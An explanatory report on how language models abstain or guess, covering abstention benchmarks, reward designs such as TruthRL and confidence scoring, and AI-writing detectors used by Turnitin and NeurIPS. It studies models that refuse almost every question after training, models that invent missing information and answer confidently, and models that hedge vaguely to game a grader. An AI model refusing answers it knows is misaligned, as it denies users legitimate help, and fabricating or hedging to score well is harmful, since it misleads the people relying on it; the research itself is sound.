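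Another weakness of the artificial conflicts is that their sentences come from Wikipedia pages before and after an edit. The newer sentence may be a correction, in which case a model would be right to side with it.

The 18.7% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often the panel misjudges evidence. Comparisons between prompts are safer, since the claims and labels stayed the same, but they are still limited because results also depend on which service hosts the model. When Xu sent the same prompts to gpt-oss-120b through two hosting services, the verdicts matched on only 78% of the claims.

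### AbstentionBench and the tests that followed

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is a broader benchmark that tests whether models decline questions that have no definite answer. It contains more than 35,000 questions from 20 data sets. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion or concern recent events. Others omit information needed to answer them. One example is how much of a drug to give a dog when the question states the dose per kilogram but not her weight.

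The main measure is abstention recall, the percentage of questions a model declines out of those it should decline. A smaller language model classified each response as declining or not, and its labels matched those of human annotators 88% of the time. A model that declined everything would score 100% on recall, so Kirichenko and colleagues also measured how often abstentions were appropriate and found that they usually were.

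AbstentionBench tested 20 models, including GPT-4o and o1, and found that larger ones were hardly better than smaller ones at withholding answers they could not support. Surprisingly, reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering, made abstention 24% worse on average in the two reasoning models compared with their original versions. Abstention declined even on mathematics and science, where accuracy had improved. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing information.

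Those models are old, but the pattern persists in some newer ones. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, tested reasoning models from six families on questions from AbstentionBench and a second benchmark. The models abstained less reliably than their non-reasoning versions and than 83 people who took a similar test. They typically identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning, then kept reasoning. The comparison with people is a little unfair, because the people saw examples first and chose between "answerable" and "not definitively answerable", while the models had to write an answer. All the models were small and open, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to leading models.

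*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gives some evidence on whether models abstain when none of the listed answers is correct. It tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, first with the correct option present and then with a wrong one in its place. With the correct option present, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra, and the Claude models fell between 36% and 49%. Removing the correct option raised abstention by only about 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra.

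Abstaining when the correct option is present isn't necessarily a mistake, because the model may not know which option is correct. But how often these models abstain appears to depend much more on the model than on whether the correct option is present. Astra would look excellent if judged by recall alone, but it abstained about 74% of the time when the correct option was missing and 63% when it was present, a ratio of only about 1.2.

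Responses that look like abstention may also be verdicts. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models on questions they shouldn't have been able to answer from their training. When the models had no search tool, 32.4% of responses denied the question's premise. A model that says an event never happened, when its training data simply didn't cover the event, has treated missing evidence as evidence that the event didn't happen.

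*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out that AbstentionBench has only two classes, answerable and unanswerable. The benchmark therefore can't show whether models distinguish conflicting evidence from insufficient evidence.

### How often leading models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing directly. Its benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, asks 3,000 factual questions in areas such as law, health and business. What it calls the hallucination rate is

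$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{questions not attempted}}$$

The rate is the share of guesses among the questions a model failed to answer correctly, not among all questions. A model with a rate of 50% could still answer most questions correctly.

Leading models differ widely. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, without a loss of accuracy. On the version of the test introduced in October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have reached rates of 4% at some settings. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67. The net score is correct answers minus wrong ones, so it must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, more than half of the 21% it didn't get right.

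A model's guessing rate is therefore not a reliable sign of its strength. Strong models can guess often, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%. For a user who acts only on the answers given, selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong, is more informative. Claude Fable 5.2's selective risk is about 13% (12 of 91 answers, ignoring partial answers). A model that answered half the questions correctly and had a 4% hallucination rate would have a selective risk of about 4%, but it would leave nearly half the questions unanswered.

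These questions test factual recall, and a model that declines to answer when it can't recall a date may still issue a verdict about a person when the evidence is too weak. The Gemini models' restraint is encouraging, but it may not extend to accusations.

### Six abstentions in 95 claims

*Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (Yang, 2026) presents a fact-checker that can answer "uncertain". It uses GPT-5.4 to search the web and academic papers, run code where that helps, and decide whether the evidence is good enough for a verdict. On a benchmark of 95 claims, it abstained on six and was right on 87 of the other 89 (97.8%).

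The system that could abstain made two errors and left six claims undecided. A version that searched the web and had to answer every claim also made two errors, getting 93 of 95 right (97.9%). Even without any tools, GPT-5.4 was right on 92 claims, so abstention could have prevented only three errors.

With numbers this small, chance could easily hide a real benefit. Two errors in 89 answers are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from below 1% to close to 8%. The system abstained on three of the 57 true claims (5.3%) and three of the 38 false ones (7.9%). Yang concludes from the equal counts that abstention doesn't indicate whether a claim is true, but the rates differ, and six cases are too few to show whether that difference is real. A real difference would matter in an accusation, as it did with the firearms examiners' "inconclusive" answers.

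### Accusations against real people

None of these benchmarks measures how often a model wrongly accuses a real person, and their mix of cases makes the results hard to apply to other settings. More than half of the AVeriTeC claims in the conflict test had conflicting evidence because Xu deliberately collected such claims. In the part of AVeriTeC that supplied the clear-cut claims, only 38 of 500 claims are labeled as having conflicting evidence.

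The panel called 77% of conflicting claims conflicting, but it also gave that verdict on 17% of clear-cut claims and 14% of those with too little evidence. If those rates held across the 500 claims, it would call about 107 of them conflicting, of which only about 29 would actually be labeled that way. So a model that abstains sensibly on a benchmark could overwhelm reviewers with clear cases when real conflicts are rare.

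The scoring also does not account for the different harms of a false accusation and a missed case, because "supports" and "refutes" count as the same error when the evidence conflicts. In the conflict test, annotators supplied evidence from both sides, but an instructor who suspects a student may give a model the detector's score and leave out the student's explanation.

A more realistic test could start with essays that students wrote before ChatGPT existed, along with their drafts, and add a small share of essays known to be AI-written. Researchers could then vary that share, remove the drafts from some cases, and count false accusations separately from missed violations and abstentions.

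## Training experiments: how models learn to withhold a verdict

Benchmarks also affect how developers train models, because developers want high scores. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks reward guessing. If a correct answer earns 1 point while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. For example, a model that guesses a stranger's birthday at random scores 1/365 of a point on average. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues checked gave no credit for "I don't know". Training that rewards only correct answers creates the same incentive.

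### Confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target $t$ in the instructions and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still earns 0. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right then expects to score

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

by answering. This is above zero when $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p > t$.

With a target of 0.9, an error loses 9 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right would lose a point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9), so it should abstain. At 95%, it would gain half a point. This is Chow's rule expressed as exam scoring, where abstaining scores 1 point less than a right answer and an error scores 10 points less.

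Some earlier tests also deducted points for errors, but most didn't tell the model how many. A bold model can then score best under one hidden penalty and a cautious model under another. If the instructions state a confidence target, a single model can adjust to it, and testers can check whether it does by comparing its accuracy at several targets.

One target isn't enough for accusations, because it treats a false accusation and a false clearance as equally bad. A school that wants a model to be 95% certain before accusing a student and 50% certain before clearing one would have to deduct 19 points for a false accusation and 1 point for a false clearance.

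### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

The simplest training method is fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on examples of the desired response. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, tested a version of a method called R-Tuning:

1. Ask the model each training question 256 times.
2. If every answer is wrong, replace the correct answer in the training data with "I don't know".
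3. Fine-tune the model on the edited data.

They compared it with reinforcement learning, which samples several responses to each question, scores them, and makes the responses that beat the group's average more likely. One version gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. Their own method, TruthRL, gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. These are the averages for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on four sets of factual questions that it had to answer from memory:

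| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 73% |
| R-Tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% | 54% |
| Two-valued reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 71% |
| TruthRL | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 41% |

The two-valued reward almost eliminated abstention, as Kalai and colleagues would predict. With R-Tuning, the model avoided most errors but also lost more than half of its correct answers. It seems to have learned to refuse too broadly. Strict labels weren't the cause, since a question kept its real answer if the model got it right even once in 256 tries.

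TruthRL kept more correct answers, but 41% of the answers it gave were still wrong. It did better when the model could consult documents. On one benchmark, it reduced wrong answers from another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, from 43.5% to 19.4% of questions and raised correct answers from 48.8% to 56.6%.

### Rewards that don't set the intended threshold

*TIAR* (2026) points out that rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer set the threshold for answering at 50%. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the average reward for answering is $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$, which is below zero when $p$ is below a half. A chatbot that learned this rule perfectly would accuse a student whenever guilt was more likely than not.

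*TIAR* proposes a reward for abstaining that varies with the question's difficulty. It is 1 when all the model's attempts fail, 0 when half succeed, and −1 when all succeed. Answering earns −1, 0 and 1 on average in those same cases, so the break-even point is still 50%. The change strengthens the incentive to answer very easy questions and abstain on very hard ones, without requiring the model to be more certain before it answers.

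*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) instead makes the reward for abstaining, $r$, adjustable. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when $p > (1+r)/2$, so setting $r$ to 0.8 should produce a threshold of 90%.

Models may not follow these thresholds in practice. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) retrained models using TruthRL with the reward for abstaining, $r$, set to −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which should have put the threshold at 25%, 50% and 75%. In eight of nine combinations of model and question set, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points. In one of those eight, raising $r$ from −0.5 to 0.5 even increased coverage, from 19.5% to 23.2%.

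The training algorithm may be partly responsible. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that GRPO, the algorithm behind TruthRL, can cancel the effect of the penalty's size. GRPO rescales the rewards in each group of responses by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Suppose nine of ten responses abstain and score 0, and the tenth is an error penalized 9 points. The mean is −0.9 and the standard deviation is 2.7, so the error's rescaled reward is −3. It would also be −3 if the penalty were only 1 point. A single correct answer among nine abstentions would get +3. When answers are this rare, the model learns to answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, whatever penalty the designer chose.

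### Blanket refusal

Penalties for wrong answers can also teach a model to refuse everything. If the training questions are hard enough that answering loses points on average, refusing every question raises the score to zero. The model would score best if it kept answering the easy questions, but training on the hard ones can make it answer the easy ones less often, because the same parts of the model influence its behaviour on many questions.

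Once the model almost never answers, it gets little feedback that could reverse the change. Developers often add a penalty for drifting from the original model, which should pull it back, but Che and colleagues prove that this pull fades too. The feedback and the penalty both act on the model's tendency to answer in proportion to $P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the probability that it answers. This product is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one question in a thousand.

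The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mix of easy and hard trivia questions, chosen so that answering everything would lose points. On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model still got 94–97% right. The probability stayed at 1.000 when the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions, so those questions had caused the collapse. A 7-billion-parameter model also stopped answering within ten steps and took more than 6,000 steps to start again.

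A developer could easily miss this, because the average reward rises towards zero as the model stops answering. *KARL* (2026) describes a similar "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups of responses contain only errors and refusals, so refusing always scores best in those groups. Once every response in a group is a refusal, the model has no difference in reward to learn from.

TruthRL avoided blanket refusal, so training doesn't always lead to it. Che and colleagues attribute this to TruthRL's small penalty and perhaps to training questions on which answering didn't lose points overall. They designed their own training mixture to trigger blanket refusal, and gave the model a single point at which to choose between answering and refusing. Nobody knows how often blanket refusal arises in ordinary training.

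### Rewarding honest confidence

Another approach is to make the model answer every question in training and state how likely it is to be right. Whoever deploys the model can then set a threshold for withholding answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model with the reward

$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence. A wrong answer scores −0.81 if the model said 90% and −0.01 if it said 10%.

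The squared term is a proper scoring rule, so the model gets the best expected score by stating its confidence honestly. If the true probability of being right is $p$, the expected penalty is $p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$, which is smallest when $q = p$. The expected reward is then $p^2$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Without the first term, it could get a perfect score by giving certainly wrong answers with 0% confidence.

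Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that came with ten or fewer paragraphs of text, from which they had sometimes removed the relevant ones. The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right:

| | Ordinary training | Training with the confidence reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same kind of question | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error, same kind of question | 0.37 | 0.03 |
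| Accuracy, six other question sets | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error, six other question sets | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The ordinary model was wrong 37% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, as we would expect if it assigned near-certainty to every answer. The new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions, but the error of 0.21 on unfamiliar ones is large enough to change many decisions. The model also sometimes assigned high confidence to contradictory answers, so a school might get "70% AI" from one run and "70% human" from another.

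Che and colleagues recommend this approach, with extra weight on correctness, as the remedy for blanket refusal. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model this way on a mixture that had made it refuse almost everything, and it reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy, though they ran this only once. They read the confidence from the model's internal activity, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot can state its confidence accurately in words.

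Zhang and colleagues trained a model for accuracy alone, then fitted a small classifier to its internal activity to estimate whether each answer was right. The system withheld answers that scored below a threshold. At equal coverage, its error rate averaged 1.5 percentage points below TruthRL's and 8.1 below R-Tuning's. The lead over TruthRL is modest, and the system did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons. About 26% of its answers were still wrong.

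The same researchers also checked which answers each approach withheld. About 84% of the answers TruthRL withheld would have been wrong, compared with about 85% for an untrained model with a good confidence measure. TruthRL's advantage came almost entirely from answering better, so teaching a model to abstain may not make it any better at choosing when to abstain. A school can also raise a separate threshold without retraining the model.

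### Stopping when information is missing

Tsvilodub and colleagues tried to stop reasoning models from answering after noticing that information is missing. Their reward favours stopping early. A second model reads the reasoning and finds the first sentence that mentions missing information. If that is sentence $k$ of $n$, the reward is

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times \text{correct} - 0.5 \times \frac{n-k}{n}$$

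where "correct" is 1 for a right answer or an appropriate abstention, and 0 otherwise. A model that notices the gap at sentence 10 and correctly abstains at sentence 40 earns about 0.63. If it stops at sentence 12, it earns about 0.92.

Across four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, this training improved abstention by 14.7% on average and made the reasoning 44% shorter. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 percentage points, compared with 9 for a simple length penalty. The models mostly shortened their reasoning rather than gaming the reward by delaying any mention of the missing information.

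The efficiency term probably didn't teach the models to abstain, since abstention also improved with a reward that ignored length and counted a correct abstention as a right answer. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, so the models had plenty of practice abstaining. The efficiency term mainly removed wasted reasoning. Tsvilodub and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to other subjects or prompts.

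### Making one model question another

A system can also learn when to withhold an answer without any further training. Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, set one model to defend an answer and another to challenge it:

1. The first model, the prover, chooses an answer and supports it with three to five claims that can be checked separately.
2. The second model, the verifier, accepts the argument, rejects it or challenges its weakest claim.
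3. After a challenge, the prover defends the claim or changes its answer.
4. The system reports the answer only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended answers against Claude Haiku 4.5. The system reported answers to 77% of the questions and got 84.2% of those right, compared with 52.2% on the rest. Asking Sonnet each question eight times and reporting only unanimous answers worked better. This method reported answers to 72% of the questions and got 91.5% of those right, but it took eight calls per question instead of about three.

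The method failed on Humanity's Last Exam, which has harder questions. The same pair got 15.2% of its reported answers right, 7.1 percentage points lower than for the answers it held back. Sedoc and colleagues think Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate. A stronger pair got 59% of its reported answers right and 31% of those it held back.

An argument about who wrote an essay could go wrong in the same way. The verifier could catch a contradiction in the prover's reasoning, but neither model could see the student's drafts. A claim such as "students rarely write this evenly" might go unchallenged because neither model could check it.

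### Vague hedging

A model can also avoid being wrong by being vague. "This may have been written by AI, though a student could also have written it" is true of almost any essay. If the grader treats this as a good expression of uncertainty, training will make such answers more common. Che and colleagues note that a language-model judge weakens the incentive to report confidence honestly if it gives credit to hedged answers.

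A model can hedge on every case and still have a low calibration error. Suppose half the essays in a collection are AI-written. A model that assigns 50% to every essay is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a teacher tell which ones are AI-written. A better model might assign 90% to half the essays and 10% to the others, and also be calibrated. The squared penalty averages 0.25 for the first model and 0.09 for the second. Developers therefore need to test both calibration and whether a model's confidence distinguishes between cases.

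Exact numbers can be unhelpful too. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs a certainty of 1/365 for someone's birthday. To be useful to a teacher, an answer would have to explain the source of the uncertainty and what could reduce it.

### From trivia to people

None of these experiments trained a model to withhold judgments about people. Most used short factual questions, which researchers like because a program can grade millions of answers.

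The caution may not carry over to accusations. When a model knows a fact, it tends to give the same answer each time, so agreement is a useful sign that its answers are right. When it judges an essay, it might give the same answer each time because the style always makes the same wrong impression. The confidence reward also carried over only partly from one kind of factual question to another, and judging a student is a bigger change.

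Training a model directly on accusations of AI writing would require cases with known answers, such as essays written under supervision mixed with essays known to be AI-written. Decisions by misconduct panels are a poor substitute, because the model would learn the panels' mistakes too. Even with good labels, developers would need to adjust the model's confidence to the base rate of AI-written essays in each class.

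### Developers' written rules

Under the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude should be calibrated and open about its confidence. It may openly decline to answer, but should avoid being deliberately vague. The constitution also lists assuming bad intent on thin evidence as a fault of overcautious models. That warning is mainly about users making requests, but the reasoning applies at least as well to a student who isn't in the conversation to reply.

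OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The first draft of the Spec, from May 2024, ranked outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Abstaining ranks between right and wrong answers, as it does in TruthRL's rewards, but the draft didn't assign values to the outcomes, so the ranking doesn't imply a confidence threshold for answering.

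The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec includes a rule called "Express uncertainty", according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* (thezvi). The rule is a guideline, the kind that users can most easily override with their instructions, so a teacher who demands a one-word answer might get one. Models also might not follow a rule just because it is written down. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the Spec, which includes defaults on honesty and factuality.

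### A teacher asks a chatbot

Suppose a teacher pastes a student's essay into a general-purpose chatbot and asks whether AI wrote it. The chatbot has the text but no drafts, no earlier work by the student and no record of how the essay was written.

The chatbot might reply that the essay is almost certainly AI-written, pointing to its even paragraphs, stock transitions and lack of personal detail. These features are weak evidence. If AI wrote 20% of the essays in the class, and the features are three times as common in AI-written essays as in student-written ones, they raise the probability that AI wrote this essay from 20% to about 43%. These numbers are invented, and the chatbot wouldn't know the real ones. With a confidence target of 0.9, answering "yes" would lose 4.7 points on average. Answering "no" would also lose points on average, because the probability that the student wrote it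 is only 57%.

The chatbot could instead say, "I can't determine who wrote this." That answer is true and would get full marks on a benchmark that only checks for abstention, but the teacher would still have a suspicion and no idea how to test it.

A better answer would separate the parts of the accusation. Abdaljalil and colleagues do this for scientific claims. Their system splits each claim into the conditions it requires and checks each condition against the evidence. If the evidence contradicts any essential condition, the system rejects the claim. If the evidence supports every essential condition, the system accepts it. Otherwise, the system reports that there isn't enough information.

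For the essay, the conditions might be that AI wrote a substantial part of it, that the student used the AI herself, and that the assignment forbade this. The text provides a little evidence about the first condition and none about the second, while the third can be checked against the assignment sheet. The system should therefore report that it doesn't have enough information.

The method takes its overall confidence from whichever essential condition has the clearest evidence, which would be risky here. If the evidence of AI writing only just passed the test, a clear ban on AI in the assignment sheet could still make the whole accusation look certain. Using the lowest confidence would be safer, because the accusation fails if any essential condition is false.

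The chatbot's answer could read:

> The essay is fluent and evenly structured, with few specific examples. AI models often write this way, but so do many students, so you can't tell from the text alone who wrote it or whether any AI help went beyond what your assignment allows. You could look at the revision history and any notes, compare the essay with work she did in class, and ask her to explain how she developed the argument. If the revision history is very short, you could ask whether she wrote the essay in another program and pasted it in. I wouldn't treat my impression of the style as evidence of misconduct.

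This answer leaves out a percentage because nobody has checked whether the chatbot's percentages are calibrated for essays like this one. It also gives the student a chance to respond to specific evidence. Suppose the revision history shows that she pasted in the whole essay at once, and that this is ten times as common with AI-written essays. The probability in the example rises from 43% to 88%, so a teacher who stopped there would be close to accusing her, though still short of the 90% target. If she then produces dated drafts from another program, and such drafts are 20 times as common among honest writers, the probability falls to 27%. This calculation treats the pieces of evidence as independent, which is only roughly true.

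If the teacher insists on a yes or no, the chatbot can still answer whether the text alone justifies an accusation. It has enough information to say that the text does not.

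## AI-writing detectors in universities and conferences

A purpose-built detector has an advantage over a chatbot's assessment of an essay, because its maker can measure its errors on thousands of texts of known origin. Turnitin, whose software many universities already used to look for plagiarism, launched a detector in April 2023. It checked 38 million submissions in its first six weeks, according to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023).

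### What Turnitin's percentage counts

Turnitin last updated its model for English texts in October 2026. The tool works in four steps:

1. It removes anything that isn't prose, such as headings, lists, references and code.
2. It gives each remaining sentence a score between 0 and 1, taking the surrounding text into account.
3. It labels a sentence "AI" if the score is above a threshold set by Turnitin.
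4. It reports the percentage of these sentences that it labelled "AI".

A result of 60% therefore means that 60% of the sentences crossed the threshold. It isn't a 60% probability that AI wrote the essay or that the student cheated.

The percentage also doesn't show how far each sentence's score was from the threshold. If the threshold were 0.5, an essay whose 40 sentences all scored 0.55 would get 100%, while an essay with 20 sentences at 0.99 and 20 at 0.05 would get 50%. The first result looks twice as bad, although the second essay contains much stronger signs of AI writing. Turnitin also warns that results for documents of a few hundred words are mostly "all or nothing", so a short essay that mixes a student's sentences with AI-written ones could get 100%.

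### When Turnitin withholds the figure

If an essay has fewer than 300 words of prose, the tool shows two dashes and produces no report. If it labels between 1% and 19% of the sentences "AI", it shows an asterisk instead of a percentage and highlights nothing.

Both rules go back to May 2023. Turnitin raised the minimum length from 150 words because the detector was more accurate on longer texts. It added the asterisk because false positives were more common at low percentages, as Turnitin's *AI Writing Detection* explains. The asterisk originally appeared next to the figure as a warning, but the tool now withholds the figure. Turnitin also found more false positives in the first and last few sentences of a document and changed how it counted those sentences.

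An instructor who sees the asterisk still knows that the tool found some suspected AI writing, and might hold that against the student even though Turnitin considers the finding too unreliable to quantify. The student can't see the result unless the instructor downloads the report and shares it.

Turnitin says it keeps the false positive rate below 1% for documents "with over 20% of AI writing". An entirely human essay contains no AI writing, so this presumably means that fewer than 1% of human essays get a figure of 20% or more. Before each update, the company tests the model on over 700,000 academic papers from before ChatGPT's release. This test can't show how the tool treats students who have since picked up habits from reading AI text. When asked about bias against second-language writers, Turnitin points out that it included their work in its training sample, but that doesn't replace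 publishing the false positive rate for those writers.

Turnitin accepts more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms. It estimates that a document with a 50% result could contain as much as 65% AI writing. The newest models on its list of detectable models came out in March 2026, so students can also use models that aren't on the list.

Besides warning against using the percentage as the sole basis for action, Turnitin says it makes no determination of misconduct. Some universities tell their staff the same, including the University of Melbourne, whose *Turnitin* guide states that the score doesn't indicate whether a student has engaged in misconduct. The university's separate advice, *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool*, suggests focusing on results of 20% or more and considering whether the student or the discipline tends to use formulaic language.

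### Choosing the error rate first

Turnitin chooses its own threshold, but a university could decide how many false positives it will tolerate and derive the threshold from that. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) calls this limit a policy cap. To apply a cap of 1%, an institution runs a detector on texts it knows people wrote, then finds a threshold that flags no more than 1% of them. It can then compare detectors by how much AI text each one misses under the same cap.

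A cap on the error rate is easier to transfer between detectors and kinds of text than a score threshold. Jabarian and Imas calculated the threshold that best separated human from AI text in each genre. For the detector Pangram, it was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. A university that borrowed a threshold from another setting could get a very different error rate.

The researchers used 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and had four AI models write a matching passage for each. This table shows what share of the AI passages each detector missed, with ranges covering the four models:

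| Detector | Missed at a 0.5% cap | Missed at a 1% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.35% | 0.05–0.3% |
| Originality.ai | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
| RoBERTa (open source) | Over 99% | Over 99% |

GPTZero caught no AI text when false positives were capped at 0.5%, but nearly all of it when the cap was 1%. It gave 0.71% of the human passages, about 14 of them, scores as high as it gave AI text, so no threshold could separate those passages from the AI ones. A university with a 0.5% cap could therefore meet it only by flagging nothing.

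None of the passages behind these figures were student essays, and about half came from novels. The false positive rates match the caps so closely that Jabarian and Imas seem to have set and checked the thresholds on the same passages, which makes the results look a little better than they would on new text. The sample is also too small to test very strict caps. With the cap at 0.01%, Pangram flagged one of the 1,992 human passages, which is already five times the limit.

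A cap on the false-positive rate applies to each essay, but students submit many. If a student submits 40 honest essays during a degree and each has a 1% chance of being falsely flagged, the chance of at least one false flag is 33%. This assumes the errors are independent, which they won't be if the detector keeps misjudging the same students' style. A cap also doesn't limit the share of accusations that are false, because that share also depends on the proportion of essays that are AI-written.

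### When AI imitates a writer

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested three detectors in 2026 on 495 human passages by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. It also had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write passages, either from a basic prompt such as "Write a short story about a lost dog" or by reading five passages by one of the human writers and imitating the style.

| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
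|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 |
| AI passages missed, basic prompt | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 | 1 of 297 |
| AI passages missed, imitated style | 30 of 297 | 32 of 297 | 53 of 297 |
| Of these, scientific writing | 25 of 99 | 24 of 99 | 29 of 99 |

Originality.ai wrongly flagged 10% of the human-written fiction. With thresholds that Jabarian and Imas had fitted to their own passages, it had wrongly flagged only 0.25% of novel excerpts. The two tests used different texts and settings, so a low false positive rate in one may not hold in another.

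Pangram and GPTZero did not flag any human writing as AI-generated, but their low false positive rates don't show how much AI text they would miss. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI wrote a student's science essay, and Pangram doesn't flag it. If the student would have used a basic prompt, the probability that AI wrote the essay falls almost to zero. If she would have given the AI model her old essays to imitate, the probability falls only to about 6%, because Pangram would miss about a quarter of such texts. Imitation takes little skill, so a university that relies on a detector will mostly catch students who didn't think of using it.

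The human passages in this test came from well-known writers, but Pangram also reports a test with no false positives on 25,996 student essays, some by students still learning English. If that holds up, the detector rarely mistakes these students' own writing for AI. Emily (2026), in *Pangram is not an oracle*, is suspicious of the perfect result because such results often mean that test data got into the training data or that something else went wrong with the test. Emily also objects that Pangram advertises its false positives and its misses in separate case studies. A detector that labelled everything human would never make a false accusation, so readers need both error rates for the same version and settings.

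### The NeurIPS position papers

In 2026, the position paper track of NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, used Pangram to reject papers. The track, which publishes arguments rather than experiments, required people to write their submissions themselves, use AI only for copy-editing or similar small changes, and declare how they had used it. The organisers explain what happened next in a post (NeurIPS, 2026).

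Pangram splits a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words, estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text, and flags those with a probability above 0.75. The paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged, so a paper can score 100% even if AI didn't write every word. Of about 970 submissions, 273 scored 100%.

The organisers worried that a long window could be flagged because of a few AI-written sentences, so they ran Pangram again with windows of about 100 words. This greatly changed the results:

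| Pangram score | Share of papers, default windows | Share of papers, 100-word windows |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 70.5% | 62.3% |
| At least 90% | 42.7% | 12.7% |
| 100% | 28.2% | 2.2% |

The same detector could have flagged anywhere from 2% to 70% of the same papers, depending on the window size and the cut-off. Smaller windows aren't necessarily more accurate. When the organisers tried them on ten papers written entirely by ChatGPT, three fell below 90%. Some of the papers that dropped out of the 90% group may therefore have been AI-written. The organisers accepted this to reduce false positives.

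They rejected 178 papers and asked the authors of another 123 for evidence:

| Pangram score | Further condition | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | None | Rejected | 77 |
| At least 80% | An author had another paper rejected, or had submitted several solo papers with at least one above 80% | Rejected | 79 |
| At least 50% | The authors declared no AI use or made no declaration | Rejected | 22 |
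| 80% to 90% | None | Asked for evidence | 123 |

The further conditions provide weaker corroboration than they seem to. If Pangram mistakes an author's style for AI, it may do so in all of that author's papers, so a second rejection adds little evidence. Having several solo papers is closer to bare statistical evidence. *An analysis of AI-generated content* applied the same detector and thresholds to another venue's submissions and found that solo-authored papers tended to score higher, but only as a group.

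The rule about declarations could penalise authors for telling the truth. Suppose two authors' papers both score 60%. One author declares that she used AI for permitted copy-editing, and her paper goes through to review. The other truthfully declares that he used no AI, and the organisers reject his paper. Such a case should be rare if Pangram seldom gives human papers high scores, but the second author would have no ordinary right of appeal.

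### What the organisers tested

As a control, the organisers ran Pangram on 159 papers accepted in 2022 by FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. These papers were written before ChatGPT's release, and none scored 50% or higher. A clean result on 159 papers can't rule out a false positive rate of nearly 2%, or up to 18 false flags among 970 human-written papers. However, the organisers cite audits that put Pangram's rate below 0.1%, which would mean about one. Both figures come from the default windows, and the organisers don't report a control of that size for the 100-word windows they used for their decisions.

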